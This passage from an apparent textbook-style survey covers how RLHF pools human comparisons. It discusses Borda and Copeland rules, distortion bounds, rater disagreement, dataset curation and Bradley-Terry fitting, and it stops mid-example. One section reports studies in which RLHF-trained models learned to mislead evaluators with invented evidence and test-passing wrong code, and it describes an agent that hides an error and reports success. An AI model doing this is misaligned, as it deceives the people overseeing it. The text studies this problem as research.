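All three welfare functions from the speed-limit example rank B above A. But if everyone picks the proposal that is better for them, A wins 60% of the comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model then scores A higher than B by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. These scores fit the data perfectly, and a policy that maximises the score turns the lift off.

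More comparisons wouldn't help. If 60% of residents in a second block badly needed A and 40% slightly preferred B, the records would look exactly the same, but A would be the better choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove more generally that no deterministic method working from such pooled comparisons can always rank options by average welfare, even with unlimited data.

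"Hidden context" is anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the model's input. In one example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot by asking students which advice they find helpful. Most of the students come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave it out, which is slightly more convenient for the majority and a serious loss to students who need the money.

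### The voting rule behind the pooled score

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the pooling follows a voting rule called the Borda count. Each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate earns one point for every rival that a voter places below it. Ranking candidates by total points gives the same order as ranking them by the share of voters who prefer them to a rival, averaged over all rivals.

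A Bradley-Terry model ends up with this ranking because training adjusts each option's score until its predicted average win rate matches its average win rate in the data. A higher score always means a higher predicted average win rate, so the scores rank the options in the order of their actual win rates. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn evenly from all the options, and a model free to give each option any score.

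Real networks can't set each reply's score independently, because the same parameters produce every score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes a result showing that a model that scores replies by a weighted sum of fixed features can rank one reply above another even when every rater preferred the lower-ranked one.

With only two options, the Borda count is a majority vote. With three, the result can depend on an option nobody wants. Add a copy of proposal B with a spelling mistake, and assume that everyone prefers the correct version:

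| Option | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against misspelt B | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Misspelt B | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now has the highest score, although nobody has changed their mind about the lift. A misspelt copy of A would have increased A's lead instead. The same survey notes that language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, so a fitted score can depend on which drafts were in the pool. Developers can give less weight to drafts that resemble others, but they then have to decide what counts as similar.

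Raters can also gain by misreporting. If the residents who can use the stairs pretend to prefer the misspelt copy to B, B's average falls to 40% and A wins again.

The Borda count has some appeal for a harmony model because it tends to favour options that most people find acceptable over options that some love and others hate, though critics say this rewards blandness. Its weakness is that it measures the gap between two options by how many others a person ranks between them, not by how much worse off the person would be with the lower-ranked one. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this can be good or bad. Giving less weight to extreme preferences hurts the students who need a grant, but it limits the influence of people with the most extreme views.

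Some developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice. According to the survey, this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win. A 51% majority then counts as much as a unanimous vote. In the table above, A would win under the Copeland rule.

### How much welfare can pooling lose?

The lift example assumes that people always pick what is better for them. If they choose less consistently when they care less, the comparisons also reflect how strongly they feel. Suppose residents who can't use the stairs always pick B, but the majority care so little that they pick A only 70% of the time. A then wins 42% of the comparisons, so B gets the higher score. A gets the higher score only if the majority pick it more than five times in six.

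Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out the limits of this information. They assign each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every option and assume that each person's choices follow a separate Bradley-Terry model. The parameter β sets how consistently people choose. With β = 5, a person picks an option worth 0.1 more to them than the alternative 62% of the time, and an option worth 1 more over 99% of the time.

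The distortion of a method is the best average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility the method achieves, measured in the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means the method may achieve only half the best possible average utility.

If each rater supplies one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

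which is about 2.5 when β = 5. To see why, suppose a tenth of the population values one special option at 1 and everything else at 0. The others value the special option at 0 and everything else at 0.044. With β = 5, every comparison between any two options comes out fifty-fifty, because the minority's strong preference shifts the results exactly as much as the majority's weak one. Yet the special option has an average utility of 0.10, and all the others have 0.04. Even with unlimited comparisons, nobody could do better than guess which option is special.

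Standard RLHF has a worse guarantee. Without a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, its distortion at β = 5 is above 2.5 and at most 6.4, and for large β it is at least about β. With a limit on the KL divergence, the distortion can grow exponentially with β.

The damage arises when raters mostly compare options with one that the reference policy hardly ever produces. If no single set of scores can fit all the results, training fits the pairs that appear most often and gets the rarer pairs wrong. The KL limit then keeps the policy away from the option used in most comparisons, so it has to choose between two others whose order the score may have reversed. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the damage can be when the comparisons come from the reference policy itself. All these results describe the worst case for a single prompt, and do not show how often real preference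 data come close to that case.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee, with or without a KL limit. It looks for a policy whose replies raters would prefer at least half the time, on average, against those of any other policy the limit allows. Because this holds even against the allowed policy with the highest average welfare, the chosen policy's average welfare can't be too far below that maximum. When majorities form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the method chooses among the options at random. It doesn't fit a score, so developers no longer have one number to use as a filter. The lift would also still lose, because with only two proposals the method chooses whichever one the majority prefers.

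### Keeping the disagreement in the model

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a value model that gives each option a distribution of scores. One version predicts the average and spread of the distribution, and another predicts a probability for each of a set of evenly spaced scores. A cautious developer can then rank options by the low end of their distributions.

They tested this on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, without telling the model which of the two qualities the raters had judged. They also collected pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful replies. An ordinary value model preferred the harmful reply in 25.1% of cases. Ranking replies by the 1st percentile of the evenly spaced version's score distribution reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. Without this cautious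 ranking, the same model preferred the harmful reply in 32.1% of cases, so the distribution alone didn't help.

The disagreement in this test was between two labelling tasks, not between groups of people with different values. A wide distribution doesn't show who objects or why. In the lift example, the model with an average and a spread couldn't identify from the 60–40 split whether A or B had the wide range of scores. Scoring cautiously would also penalize any option that divides people, including one that a minority badly needs.

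Another approach is to train several value models whose votes match the split of opinion. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) call a set of models pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of replies, the weighted share of models preferring one reply equals the share of people who do. In the lift example, a model with 60% of the weight would prefer A and another with 40% would prefer B. The developers wouldn't need to know who the raters were, but they would need several people's choices on the same pair.

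A fairly small set of models is enough for approximate calibration. Halving the acceptable average squared error only doubles the upper bound on the number of models needed. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, even for one prompt when every percentage is known. Halpern and colleagues instead add models one at a time, training each on the remaining error. The resulting sets matched the split of opinion better than any single deterministic score could.

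Each model then needs its own policy, which makes the system more expensive to train and run. Many different sets of models also fit the same percentages, so a model in the set needn't represent any actual group. Developers still have to decide whether to show users several answers, let them pick a policy, or choose one at random in proportion to its weight. Showing several answers suits a request for advice, but it doesn't work for the lift, which has to be either on or off. Choosing a policy at random would turn the lift off 60% of the time.

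If developers know which group each rater belongs to, they can fit a separate score for each group and choose how to combine the scores. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) treated countries as groups and trained a small language model to predict answers to opinion surveys. They combined the groups' rewards by the minimum, the average, the maximum, or an adaptive rule that gives more weight to groups the model has served badly so far. They report that the adaptive rule was the fairest and that its alignment scores remained competitive. But their fairness index measures how similar the groups' rewards are, so a model that served every country equally badly would score perfectly. Predicting survey answers is also very different from deciding what those countries would accept.

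Separate scores work only if there is enough data from each group and the members of each group want much the same things. Halpern and colleagues cite evidence that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. In the block of flats, data on age or income might miss the one fact that matters, whether a resident can climb the stairs.

An easier change is to ask each rater more than one question. With one comparison per person, a population that is indifferent looks the same as one evenly split between strong opposite views. If we asked each person the same question twice, and they answered afresh, indifferent people would often contradict themselves and people with strong views rarely would. The survey reports that, under certain assumptions about people's preferences, two comparisons per rater are enough to recover the full mix of preferences in a population. Developers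 could then apply whichever welfare function they chose, but they would have to record which answers came from the same person.

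## Collecting comparisons and judging their quality

No method of fitting or combining scores can recover information that nobody collected. Before raters start work, developers decide which replies to pair, who will judge them, what to ask and which answers to allow. These decisions determine what the raters' choices can be evidence for.

### From a prompt to a label

A comparison gives information only about the difference between its two options. If every pair compares a polite reply with a rude one, the data won't help a value model choose between two polite replies that differ on whether to lie to a man with dementia. Closely matched pairs teach finer distinctions, but raters disagree about them more. Developers can sometimes build pairs whose answer they know in advance, though rarely for moral questions. Lambert gives the example of asking a model to describe the ocean, once with an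 instruction to use only lowercase and once without. The lowercase reply is the better answer to the full request, and a program can check it, so no person has to label the pair.

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) reports that Anthropic largely let the crowdworkers who rated replies use their own intuitions about what is helpful or harmful, hoping that variety would make up for lighter checking. OpenAI chose raters partly by how often they agreed with its own researchers. Raters selected this way will show high agreement, but that agreement is weak evidence of how the public would judge the same replies. Buying the data is wasteful. Lambert describes a typical contract of about $500,000, delivered in batches, with much of the early work thrown away while the buyer and vendor settle what they want.

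A label's meaning depends on the instructions raters receive, which companies seldom publish. A rater who thinks every lie is wrong could still pick the reply that comforts the dementia patient's son if the question is "Which reply is kinder?" If the question is just "Which is better?", the rater has to guess whether kindness or honesty matters more.

Developers also choose whether to record ties and strength of preference. In MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs, raters could call a tie or say that one reply was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, raters scored each reply separately from 1 to 5, so the gap between the scores shows the strength of the preference. Most developers then reduce these answers to a winner and a loser. When ties aren't allowed, a rater who sees no difference still has to pick, and that pick is recorded the same way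 as a strong preference.

MultiPref used four raters per pair, and HelpSteer2 used three to five. A budget of 40,000 labels could cover 40,000 pairs once or 10,000 pairs four times. Labeling each pair once covers more situations but doesn't show which pairs people disagree about. A developer can compromise by collecting extra labels for a random sample of the pairs.

### How much raters agree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined raters' individual labels in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Raters disagreed about which reply was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, even leaving out pairs where no one had more than a slight preference. Raters had strong preferences for opposite replies in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

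Cohen's kappa measures agreement between raters, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. A weighted version, which counts large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, both low. The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with high disagreement, so its raters appeared to agree more than they did.

Disagreement limits how accurate a value model can appear. Suppose a single label matches the majority view 75% of the time. A model that always gives the majority answer then scores only 75% against single labels, and no model can do better without information about who is rating. If a label matches the majority with probability q, and the model gives the majority answer with probability m regardless of whether the label does, then

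measured accuracy = m × q + (1 − m) × (1 − q)

If each label matches the majority answer with probability q = 0.75, a model that gives the majority answer 90% of the time scores 70%. A perfect model scores 75%, so a ten-point difference in accuracy appears as only five points. Noisy labels therefore make value models look more alike than they are. Testing against the majority of five independent labels would raise a perfect model's score to about 90%.

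The rate at which two raters agree isn't enough to work out the ceiling, which is the highest accuracy a model can reach when predicting individual raters' choices. If every pair splits people 75 to 25, two raters agree 62.5% of the time. If half the pairs are unanimous and the other half split evenly, two raters agree 75% of the time. The ceiling is 75% in both cases. In the second case, a model could match the majority on every pair that has one and still look mediocre, because its accuracy would be only 75%.

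A model's low score does not prove that the labels are bad. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, known as HH-RLHF. All scored below 0.74 on ROC-AUC, a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Giving the models four extra inputs (the reply's length, its toxicity, whether it refused, and its similarity to the prompt) raised the best score to 0.84. All four can be computed from text the models already had. If this result holds up, the models' own limitations, rather than the labels, kept the earlier scores below 0.74.

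### Careless, confused or opposed

Two raters can disagree because one was careless, because they understood the question differently, or because they want different things. To find out which was most common, Zhang and colleagues read samples of pairs that divided raters and noted the likely causes, often several for the same pair. Length was the most common, noted in 38% of the sampled pairs from MultiPref and 44% from HelpSteer2. Formatting was noted in 20% and 32%, and unclear prompts in 20% and 22%. One unclear prompt told the chatbot to pretend to be a database server. In one reply the chatbot described itself as a server, and in the other it displayed a command prompt and waited. Both are reasonable readings of the request.

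Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects raters' differing tastes and perspectives, not mistakes. That is plausible, but their category for errors covers mistakes in the replies, which raters may miss or weigh differently. It doesn't cover carelessness by the raters, and no one can tell from the replies whether a rater was tired or pressed the wrong button.

Asking raters to repeat comparisons gives better evidence than asking once, because it can separate raters who are indifferent from those who firmly disagree with each other. Developers can show raters some of the same pairs a few days later, with the order of the replies swapped, and mix in pairs with obvious answers. They can then clarify the instructions for a random half of the raters and compare the two halves' answers.

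| Cause | Same rater, same pair, asked again | With clearer instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carelessness | Answers change, even on obvious pairs | Little improvement |
| Ambiguous question | Most raters repeat their answers | Raters move closer together |
| Real disagreement | Most raters repeat their answers | The split remains |
| Close call for each rater | Answers change, but only on difficult pairs | The split may remain |

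If raters split 60 to 40 on a pair only because each of them is unsure, a rater asked twice will give the same answer 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). In practice, disagreement has more than one cause, so asking twice can help estimate how much each cause contributes but can't identify the cause behind every label.

### The same moral choice on another day

Some of the best evidence on repeated moral choices comes from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), in which participants chose which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. They answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six questions appeared repeatedly, with the patients and their details reordered to make the questions harder to recognise.

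In one difficult case, patient A would gain 25 years of life from the transplant and had two elderly dependents. Patient B would gain 20 years and had one dependent, but had waited two years longer and would be able to work more. Participants chose A 63% of the time.

The analysis of the larger study covered 52 people. They gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time on three easy questions and 86% to 88% of the time on three controversial ones. Only five people never changed an answer to any of the six questions.

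Carelessness doesn't explain this well, because the same people were almost perfectly consistent on the easy questions, and on the controversial ones they took longer when departing from their usual answer (11 to 14 seconds on average, against 9 to 10). Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person's choices. On the controversial questions, people changed their answers more often when the model gave the two patients similar scores, which suggests that these were close calls.

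A preference model can make good use of inconsistent answers to the same comparison. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if someone picks A over B 86% of the time, their score for A is about 1.8 higher than their score for B. A single answer shows only one choice, which has a 14% chance of being the one the person usually rejects. Taking the majority of three independent answers would cut that chance to about 5%.

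Repeating a question helps less if the person's standard is changing. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) looked for such changes in 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Participants gave different answers to the same question about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on its difficulty. Models fitted to a person's separate sessions also tended to agree less when the sessions were further apart, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

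People with consistent answers tended to rely on fewer features of the patients in later sessions. They may have been getting tired or have worked out what mattered to them. A developer would want to ignore changes caused by fatigue and follow a considered change of view, but both can produce the same choices. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which happened and that researchers need to collect people's reasons.

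The least consistent participants were also the hardest to predict. A Bradley-Terry network's error rate was 16 percentage points higher for them than for the most consistent group. Part of that difference is unavoidable, since nobody can reliably predict a person who answers the same question both ways. But in three of four tests, the error for this group also grew with the number of questions since training. Changing standards or growing fatigue could cause that growth, but constant noise wouldn't. The study lasted only days and used hypothetical patients, so it provides little evidence about how moral views change over years.

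Asking people for their reasons can change their answers. In the interviews reported in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), four participants changed their minds about whether a feature mattered as they reasoned about it. Two of them did so when the interviewer asked why a patient's dependents should count. Others wanted more information and said it might change their initial judgement.

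Even a stable answer doesn't show what rule a person used. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) describes people who care whether a patient has any dependents but not how many. If such a rater prefers a parent of one to a patient with no children, a model that adds points for each child would fit that choice. It could then rank a parent of three above a parent of one who has waited longer, while the rater would choose the parent of one. The two rules give the same answers on many familiar cases, so the mistake may only appear on new ones. Cousins and colleagues built models that can learn such thresholds, and these predicted people's choices about who should receive a kidney at least as well as earlier methods.

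### Faults that raters share

Taking the majority vote of more raters cancels random mistakes but amplifies biases the raters share. Suppose two replies are equally good, and each rater independently has a 60% chance of picking the longer one. The majority of five raters picks the longer one 68% of the time, and the majority of 101 does so about 98% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that raters as a group tend to favour long replies, even though individuals often disagree about the right length. Other research has found that people approve flawed answers when they are worded assertively. Checking a claim takes effort, and a hurried rater has less reason to check a reply that sounds confident. Developers can measure both biases by changing only the length or tone of a reply and seeing whether raters' choices change.

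Some faults are hard to spot in the time evaluators have. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. A small language model generated an answer to a question about a long passage and an argument for that answer. A human evaluator had three minutes to decide whether the answer was correct, with a bonus for getting it right. In a second task, students had ten minutes to judge a computer program and could run their own tests on it.

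The researchers compared each model before and after training it with a reward meant to approximate human approval. For the reading task, one reward was a value model fitted to people's judgements of similar answers. Training with it made people approve answers more often, but the answers were barely more correct. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 41.0% of the answers before training and 65.1% after.

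For programs, the reward depended only on whether the code passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that evaluators mostly wrote simple tests themselves. The share of wrong programs that evaluators accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points. The trained models learned to write incorrect code that passed the evaluators' tests, and to support wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence.

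The passages were about 5,000 tokens long, so nobody could have read one properly in three minutes. The result therefore applies most directly to hurried evaluation and to the small models in the study. But the people whose judgements were used to train that value model had no time limit, so giving raters more time during data collection did not prevent the problem.

Giving raters more time doesn't help if the interface hides the relevant events. Suppose two AI agents try to install some software and hit the same error, and the rater sees only their closing reports. One agent reports that a step failed. The other hides the error and reports success. The rater prefers the second agent, and so would every other rater who saw the same reports. Their agreement would be high only because they all lacked the same information.

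*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses this problem, known as partial observability, mathematically. It identifies two ways ordinary RLHF can go wrong when raters see only part of what happened. In "deceptive inflation", the policy makes its behaviour look better than it was. In "overjustification", it spends too much effort showing raters that it did well, at the expense of the task. The paper proves that if the policy that is best under the raters' partial view is not truly optimal, it must show at least one of these faults compared with a truly optimal policy that raters with that view would reject. Developers can reduce the problem by showing raters the agent's actions and their results as well as its report, though a full record may be too long to read.

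### Unstated rules for conflicts between principles

Raters who see everything still have to decide what matters most. Buyl and colleagues call this freedom "alignment discretion". In their example, a tired user who can't concentrate asks a chatbot for help. The chatbot could give an accurate list of possible illnesses, send the user to a doctor, or offer reassurance. The best reply depends on how the rater ranks accuracy, expert advice and reassurance.

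To measure discretion, Buyl and colleagues took 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, an earlier project that gathered principles from the public. GPT-4o judged which reply in each pair followed each principle better, or whether neither did. The pairs came from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and from PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset. In 15% to 20% of pairs, some principles favoured one reply and some favoured the other. In the rest, all the principles that favoured a reply favoured the same one, or no principle favoured either.

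When principles conflicted, raters most often favored rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Helpfulness, obedience and free speech ranked low. No principle won every time. The ranking makes sense for a dataset about avoiding harm, but it would be a poor guide for a general assistant.

Raters also went against the principles when none of them conflicted, in 28.9% of such pairs in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong, because the raters had not received this list of principles and one principle favouring a response counts as a consensus if no other principle favours the alternative. The results also depend on how the judge, GPT-4o, interpreted the principles. When GPT-4o acted as a rater, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, but that consensus came from its own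 judgements.

The findings are better evidence that labels don't record important decisions than that raters decide badly. Value models fitted to the same data ranked the principles much as the raters did, so they had learned priorities that nobody wrote down. The Harvard SEAS news article *SEAS Researchers Expose Hidden “Alignment Discretion” Shaping AI Behavior* reports that the team wants developers to document these choices and let people review and correct them, as a legal system does. A practical first step would be to ask raters which principle decided each difficult case.

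### Widening the range of raters and replies

PRISM, the dataset that supplied the question about South Africa's president, is designed to show whose preferences it contains. Its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, answered a survey about their backgrounds and what they wanted from a chatbot, then talked to 21 language models. They rated the replies on a scale from 1 to 100, and each rating is linked to the person's survey answers, so researchers can compare groups or follow one person across several conversations. Because participants mostly chose their own prompts, few people judged the same replies, which makes it harder to separate differences between people from differences between conversations.

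Community Alignment is a 2025 dataset of almost 200,000 comparisons made by raters in five countries, with some prompts judged by many raters. Its developers had found that language models tend to give very similar answers, which leaves even people with different values little to choose between, so they prompted a model for sets of replies that differed from one another.

It is important for a harmony model that the options being compared differ in ways that matter to the raters. If two proposals for a block of flats both keep the lift running, recruiting residents who can't use the stairs wouldn't help, because their choice between the proposals wouldn't show how much they need the lift. Being a rater in either dataset also doesn't make someone a representative of their country.

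### Filtering and relabelling

The simplest way to clean a dataset is to remove pairs on which raters disagree. This can remove careless labels, but it also removes evidence that people want different things. That evidence matters most for a harmony model, because a dissenting label may come from the one person who finds an option unacceptable.

Keeping only the majority's choice has a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues tested value models on MultiPref pairs that most raters had called a tie. On average, a model trained on majority labels gave the reply it scored higher a 66% chance of winning, compared with 58% for a model trained on every individual label and 76% for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a strong value model at the time. Training on every label made the model less overconfident about ties, but Zhang and colleagues found that it still didn't distinguish well between pairs on which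 raters disagreed and pairs on which they agreed.

Models can also help find suspicious labels. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) found that a value model trained partly on HH-RLHF still disagreed with the dataset's human labels on 26% of pairs. GPT-4 Turbo, used to assess the replies for helpfulness and harmlessness, agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs where the value model had agreed with it both before and after training on HH-RLHF, but on only 34% of those where the value model had disagreed both times. A label is worth checking when two separately trained models disagree with it. But both models may prefer eloquent text, so their agreement doesn't justify reversing the label automatically.

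Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of value models released in 2025, used AI-assisted curation on a much larger scale, starting with 40 million preference pairs. People checked a small part of the data with the help of search tools and language models, and their judgements guided automatic labelling and filtering of the rest. The final models were trained on about 26 million pairs and led several standard benchmarks, although the largest had only 8 billion parameters. The developers' own experiments indicate that both the curation and the amount of data contributed to these results.

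These results are good evidence that cleaning improves performance on tasks with fairly clear answers, such as spotting a factual mistake. They are weaker evidence for moral judgements, because an automatic filter that keeps the labels models rate as consistent tends to discard unusual but sincere views along with errors. Developers can check for this by setting aside a random sample before cleaning, asking the original raters about the rejected labels in it, and counting how many stand by their choice.

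## Fitting a score to the comparisons

Training adjusts a value model's scores until they account for the raters' choices as well as possible. The Bradley-Terry model links the two. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies to the same prompt, then

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function. Read backwards, the gap between the scores is the natural logarithm of the odds. If raters pick A four times as often as B, the gap should be ln 4, or 1.39.

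Each comparison adds a penalty, called the loss, and training tries to make the total as small as possible:

loss = −ln σ(score of the chosen reply − score of the other reply)

In the dementia example, reply B scored 1.5 higher than reply A. The comparison adds 0.20 to the loss if the rater picks B and 1.70 if the rater picks A.

The slope of the loss with respect to the gap between the two scores is −(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. Each comparison raises the chosen reply's score and lowers the other's in proportion to 1 − p. If the model gives B a probability of 0.82, a vote for B widens the gap with a weight of 0.18, and a vote for A narrows it with a weight of 0.82. These effects cancel when 82% of raters pick B, so the fitted gap predicts the raters' actual split.

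The output layer that developers add to the language model computes the score as a weighted sum of features, which are numbers that the rest of the network produces from the prompt and reply (4,096 of them in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA). Liu and colleagues point out that if the rest of the network stayed fixed, fitting the score would be logistic regression on the differences between the two replies' features. In practice, training changes the whole network, so the features change along with the output layer's weights. In both cases, a reply that no rater has seen gets its score from features it shares with replies that raters compared.

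### Three replies and a cycle

Suppose raters pick A over B 80% of the time and B over C 70% of the time. The gaps between their scores are 1.39 and 0.85, which puts A 2.23 above C, so the model predicts that A beats C about 90% of the time without anyone comparing the two. A limited number of comparisons can therefore rank a large number of replies, but only if preferences add up in this way.

Now suppose someone collects the missing comparisons, and 60% of raters choose C over A. If each pair is compared equally often, the best fit gives B and C the same score and puts A 0.41 above them.

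| Pair | Raters' choices | Model fitted to the first two pairs | Model fitted to all three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A over B | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| B over C | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| A over C | 40% | 90% | 60% |

Every prediction is now 20 points off, and collecting more data of the same kind wouldn't help. A still has the highest score, so a system choosing between A and C would pick A, even though most raters prefer C.

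A group can produce such a cycle even if each member is consistent. If a third of raters rank the replies A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Disagreement between consistent raters can't fully explain the numbers in the table, though. Someone with a fixed ranking can agree with at most two of the three majorities, so if every rater had one, the three percentages would add up to at most 200. The percentages in the table are 80, 70 and 60, which add up to 210. If the same people judged all three pairs, at least one in ten of their sets of answers was cyclic. Perhaps they noticed a different feature in each pair. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models labels in roughly this way, as considered judgements filtered through what the rater attended to.

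It is hard to say how common cycles are. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if each rater ranks the replies in a random order, the probability of a cycle somewhere in the majority's preferences approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of replies grows. But real raters don't rank at random, and most will put a sensible answer above gibberish. When a language model supplies the labels, researchers usually treat its circular choices as noise, but *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that they can come from a mixture of individually coherent orderings, as a majority's can.

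### What the comparisons leave open

The loss depends only on the gaps between scores for replies to the same prompt, so adding the same amount to all of a prompt's scores leaves the fit unchanged, and that amount can differ from one prompt to the next. So if the best reply to the son scores 1.9 and the best letter to the tenant scores 0.6, those scores don't show that the chatbot handled the son's question better.

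A trained network gives the scores for each prompt's replies a definite overall level, but that level comes from the network's starting parameters and the way it generalises. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore describes the zero point as arbitrary for each prompt. This matters when scores are used to veto replies, and in any report that compares scores across prompts.

To set the level of the scores, developers need a convention or a different kind of label. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, measured each reply against a reference reply to the same prompt. For harmlessness, the reference was a variation on "I can't answer that". A refusal would be too low a standard for helpfulness, so they sampled 64 replies per prompt from the reference policy and used them to estimate the score that 85% of such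 replies fall below, which served as the reference.

*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) instead lets raters reject every reply, and assigns that option a score of zero. A positive score then means a reply is good enough for its prompt. Raters may expect more from an answer about the capital of France than from one about a rare illness, so the same score can still represent different standards.

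The scale can be uncertain too. The Bradley-Terry model fixes it by assuming the same amount of randomness in every choice. If a value model instead gives each reply its own average score and spread (standard deviation), doubling all the averages and spreads leaves every predicted choice unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that two yes-or-no labels per reply are enough to determine both, provided the scores follow a normal distribution. For example, the first label could record whether a reply scores above 0 ("acceptable") and the second whether it scores above 1 ("good"). If 84% of judgements put a reply above 0 and 50% put it above 1, its average and spread are both 1.

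If every rater picks A over B, widening the gap between the two scores always lowers the loss, so no finite gap is best. A gap of 2 has a loss of 0.13 per comparison, and a gap of 5 has a loss of 0.007. When a dataset has only one label per pair, every pair looks unanimous, including those on which raters would have split evenly. The gaps stay finite mainly because the same parameters must also fit opposite choices on similar pairs, and because developers stop training early.

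Developers can also penalise large scores. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) analyses models with a Gaussian prior, which assumes that scores lie near zero unless the comparisons indicate otherwise. Such a model has exactly one best solution. If each option has its own score and the prior has a standard deviation of 1, a single win for A over B produces a gap of 0.67 between their scores, and ten wins in a row produce a gap of 2.13. The gap depends partly on how many comparisons the developers collected, so a small gap may only mean that few people compared the pair.

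### People may judge decisions by regret

For robots and other agents that act step by step, researchers often learn a reward for each step instead of a score for a finished reply, and ask people to compare two short clips of behaviour. They usually assume that people tend to prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) question this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, with the example of two cars near a brick wall. One car is speeding towards the wall but hasn't hit it when the clip ends. The other avoids a likely crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher total because it ends before the crash, yet most people would presumably prefer the second.

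Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, which is how far the behaviour fell short of the best available decisions. When actions have predictable results,

regret = best total available at the start − (reward during the clip + best total available from its end)

A delivery van that loses 1 point per step and is five steps from its destination can score at most −5. If it drives two steps towards the destination, it loses 2 points and must lose at least 3 more, so its regret is 0. If it drives two steps away, it loses the same 2 points but must lose at least 7 more, so its regret is 4. A model based on total reward predicts that people will be indifferent between clips of these two drives. If we replace reward with regret in the logistic function, the model predicts that 98% will prefer the first.

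Knox and colleagues tested both assumptions on 1,812 choices by 50 people, who had first learned the rules and payoffs of a delivery game. The regret model predicted held-out choices modestly better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for total reward and 0.69 for guessing. Both models produced good policies when fitted to large sets of these choices, and the regret model did so more often with small sets. Because participants already knew the payoffs, the experiment tested only how people apply a known goal to a clip, not how they form values. Knox and colleagues also suspect that people can judge either the decision or its outcome, depending on their training and on how the interface presents the question.

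The choice of model can greatly affect how an agent behaves. If people judge clips by total reward, comparing two clips of equal length gives no evidence about a constant added to every step's reward. A reward of −1 per step therefore fits the choices exactly as well as +1 per step. The van drives to its destination as quickly as possible with −1, but avoids arriving with +1 so that it can keep collecting reward. The regret model can distinguish the two because the constant changes which actions are best.

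The two models agree when both clips start in the same situation, run to the end of the task, and involve no chance. Two complete replies to the same prompt roughly meet these conditions if the conversation ends there. A tutor's reply in the middle of a lesson meets them less closely, since what the pupil could do next may lead a rater to prefer a hint to a full solution.

### When a preferred reply loses score

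Fageot and colleagues show that a vote for A over B can lower A's score rather than raise it, even in a very simple model. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of two features. Reply A has one unit of the first feature, B has two units of it, and C has one unit of the second feature only. With weights of 0.5 and 0.3, A scores 0.5, B scores 1.0 and C scores 0.3.

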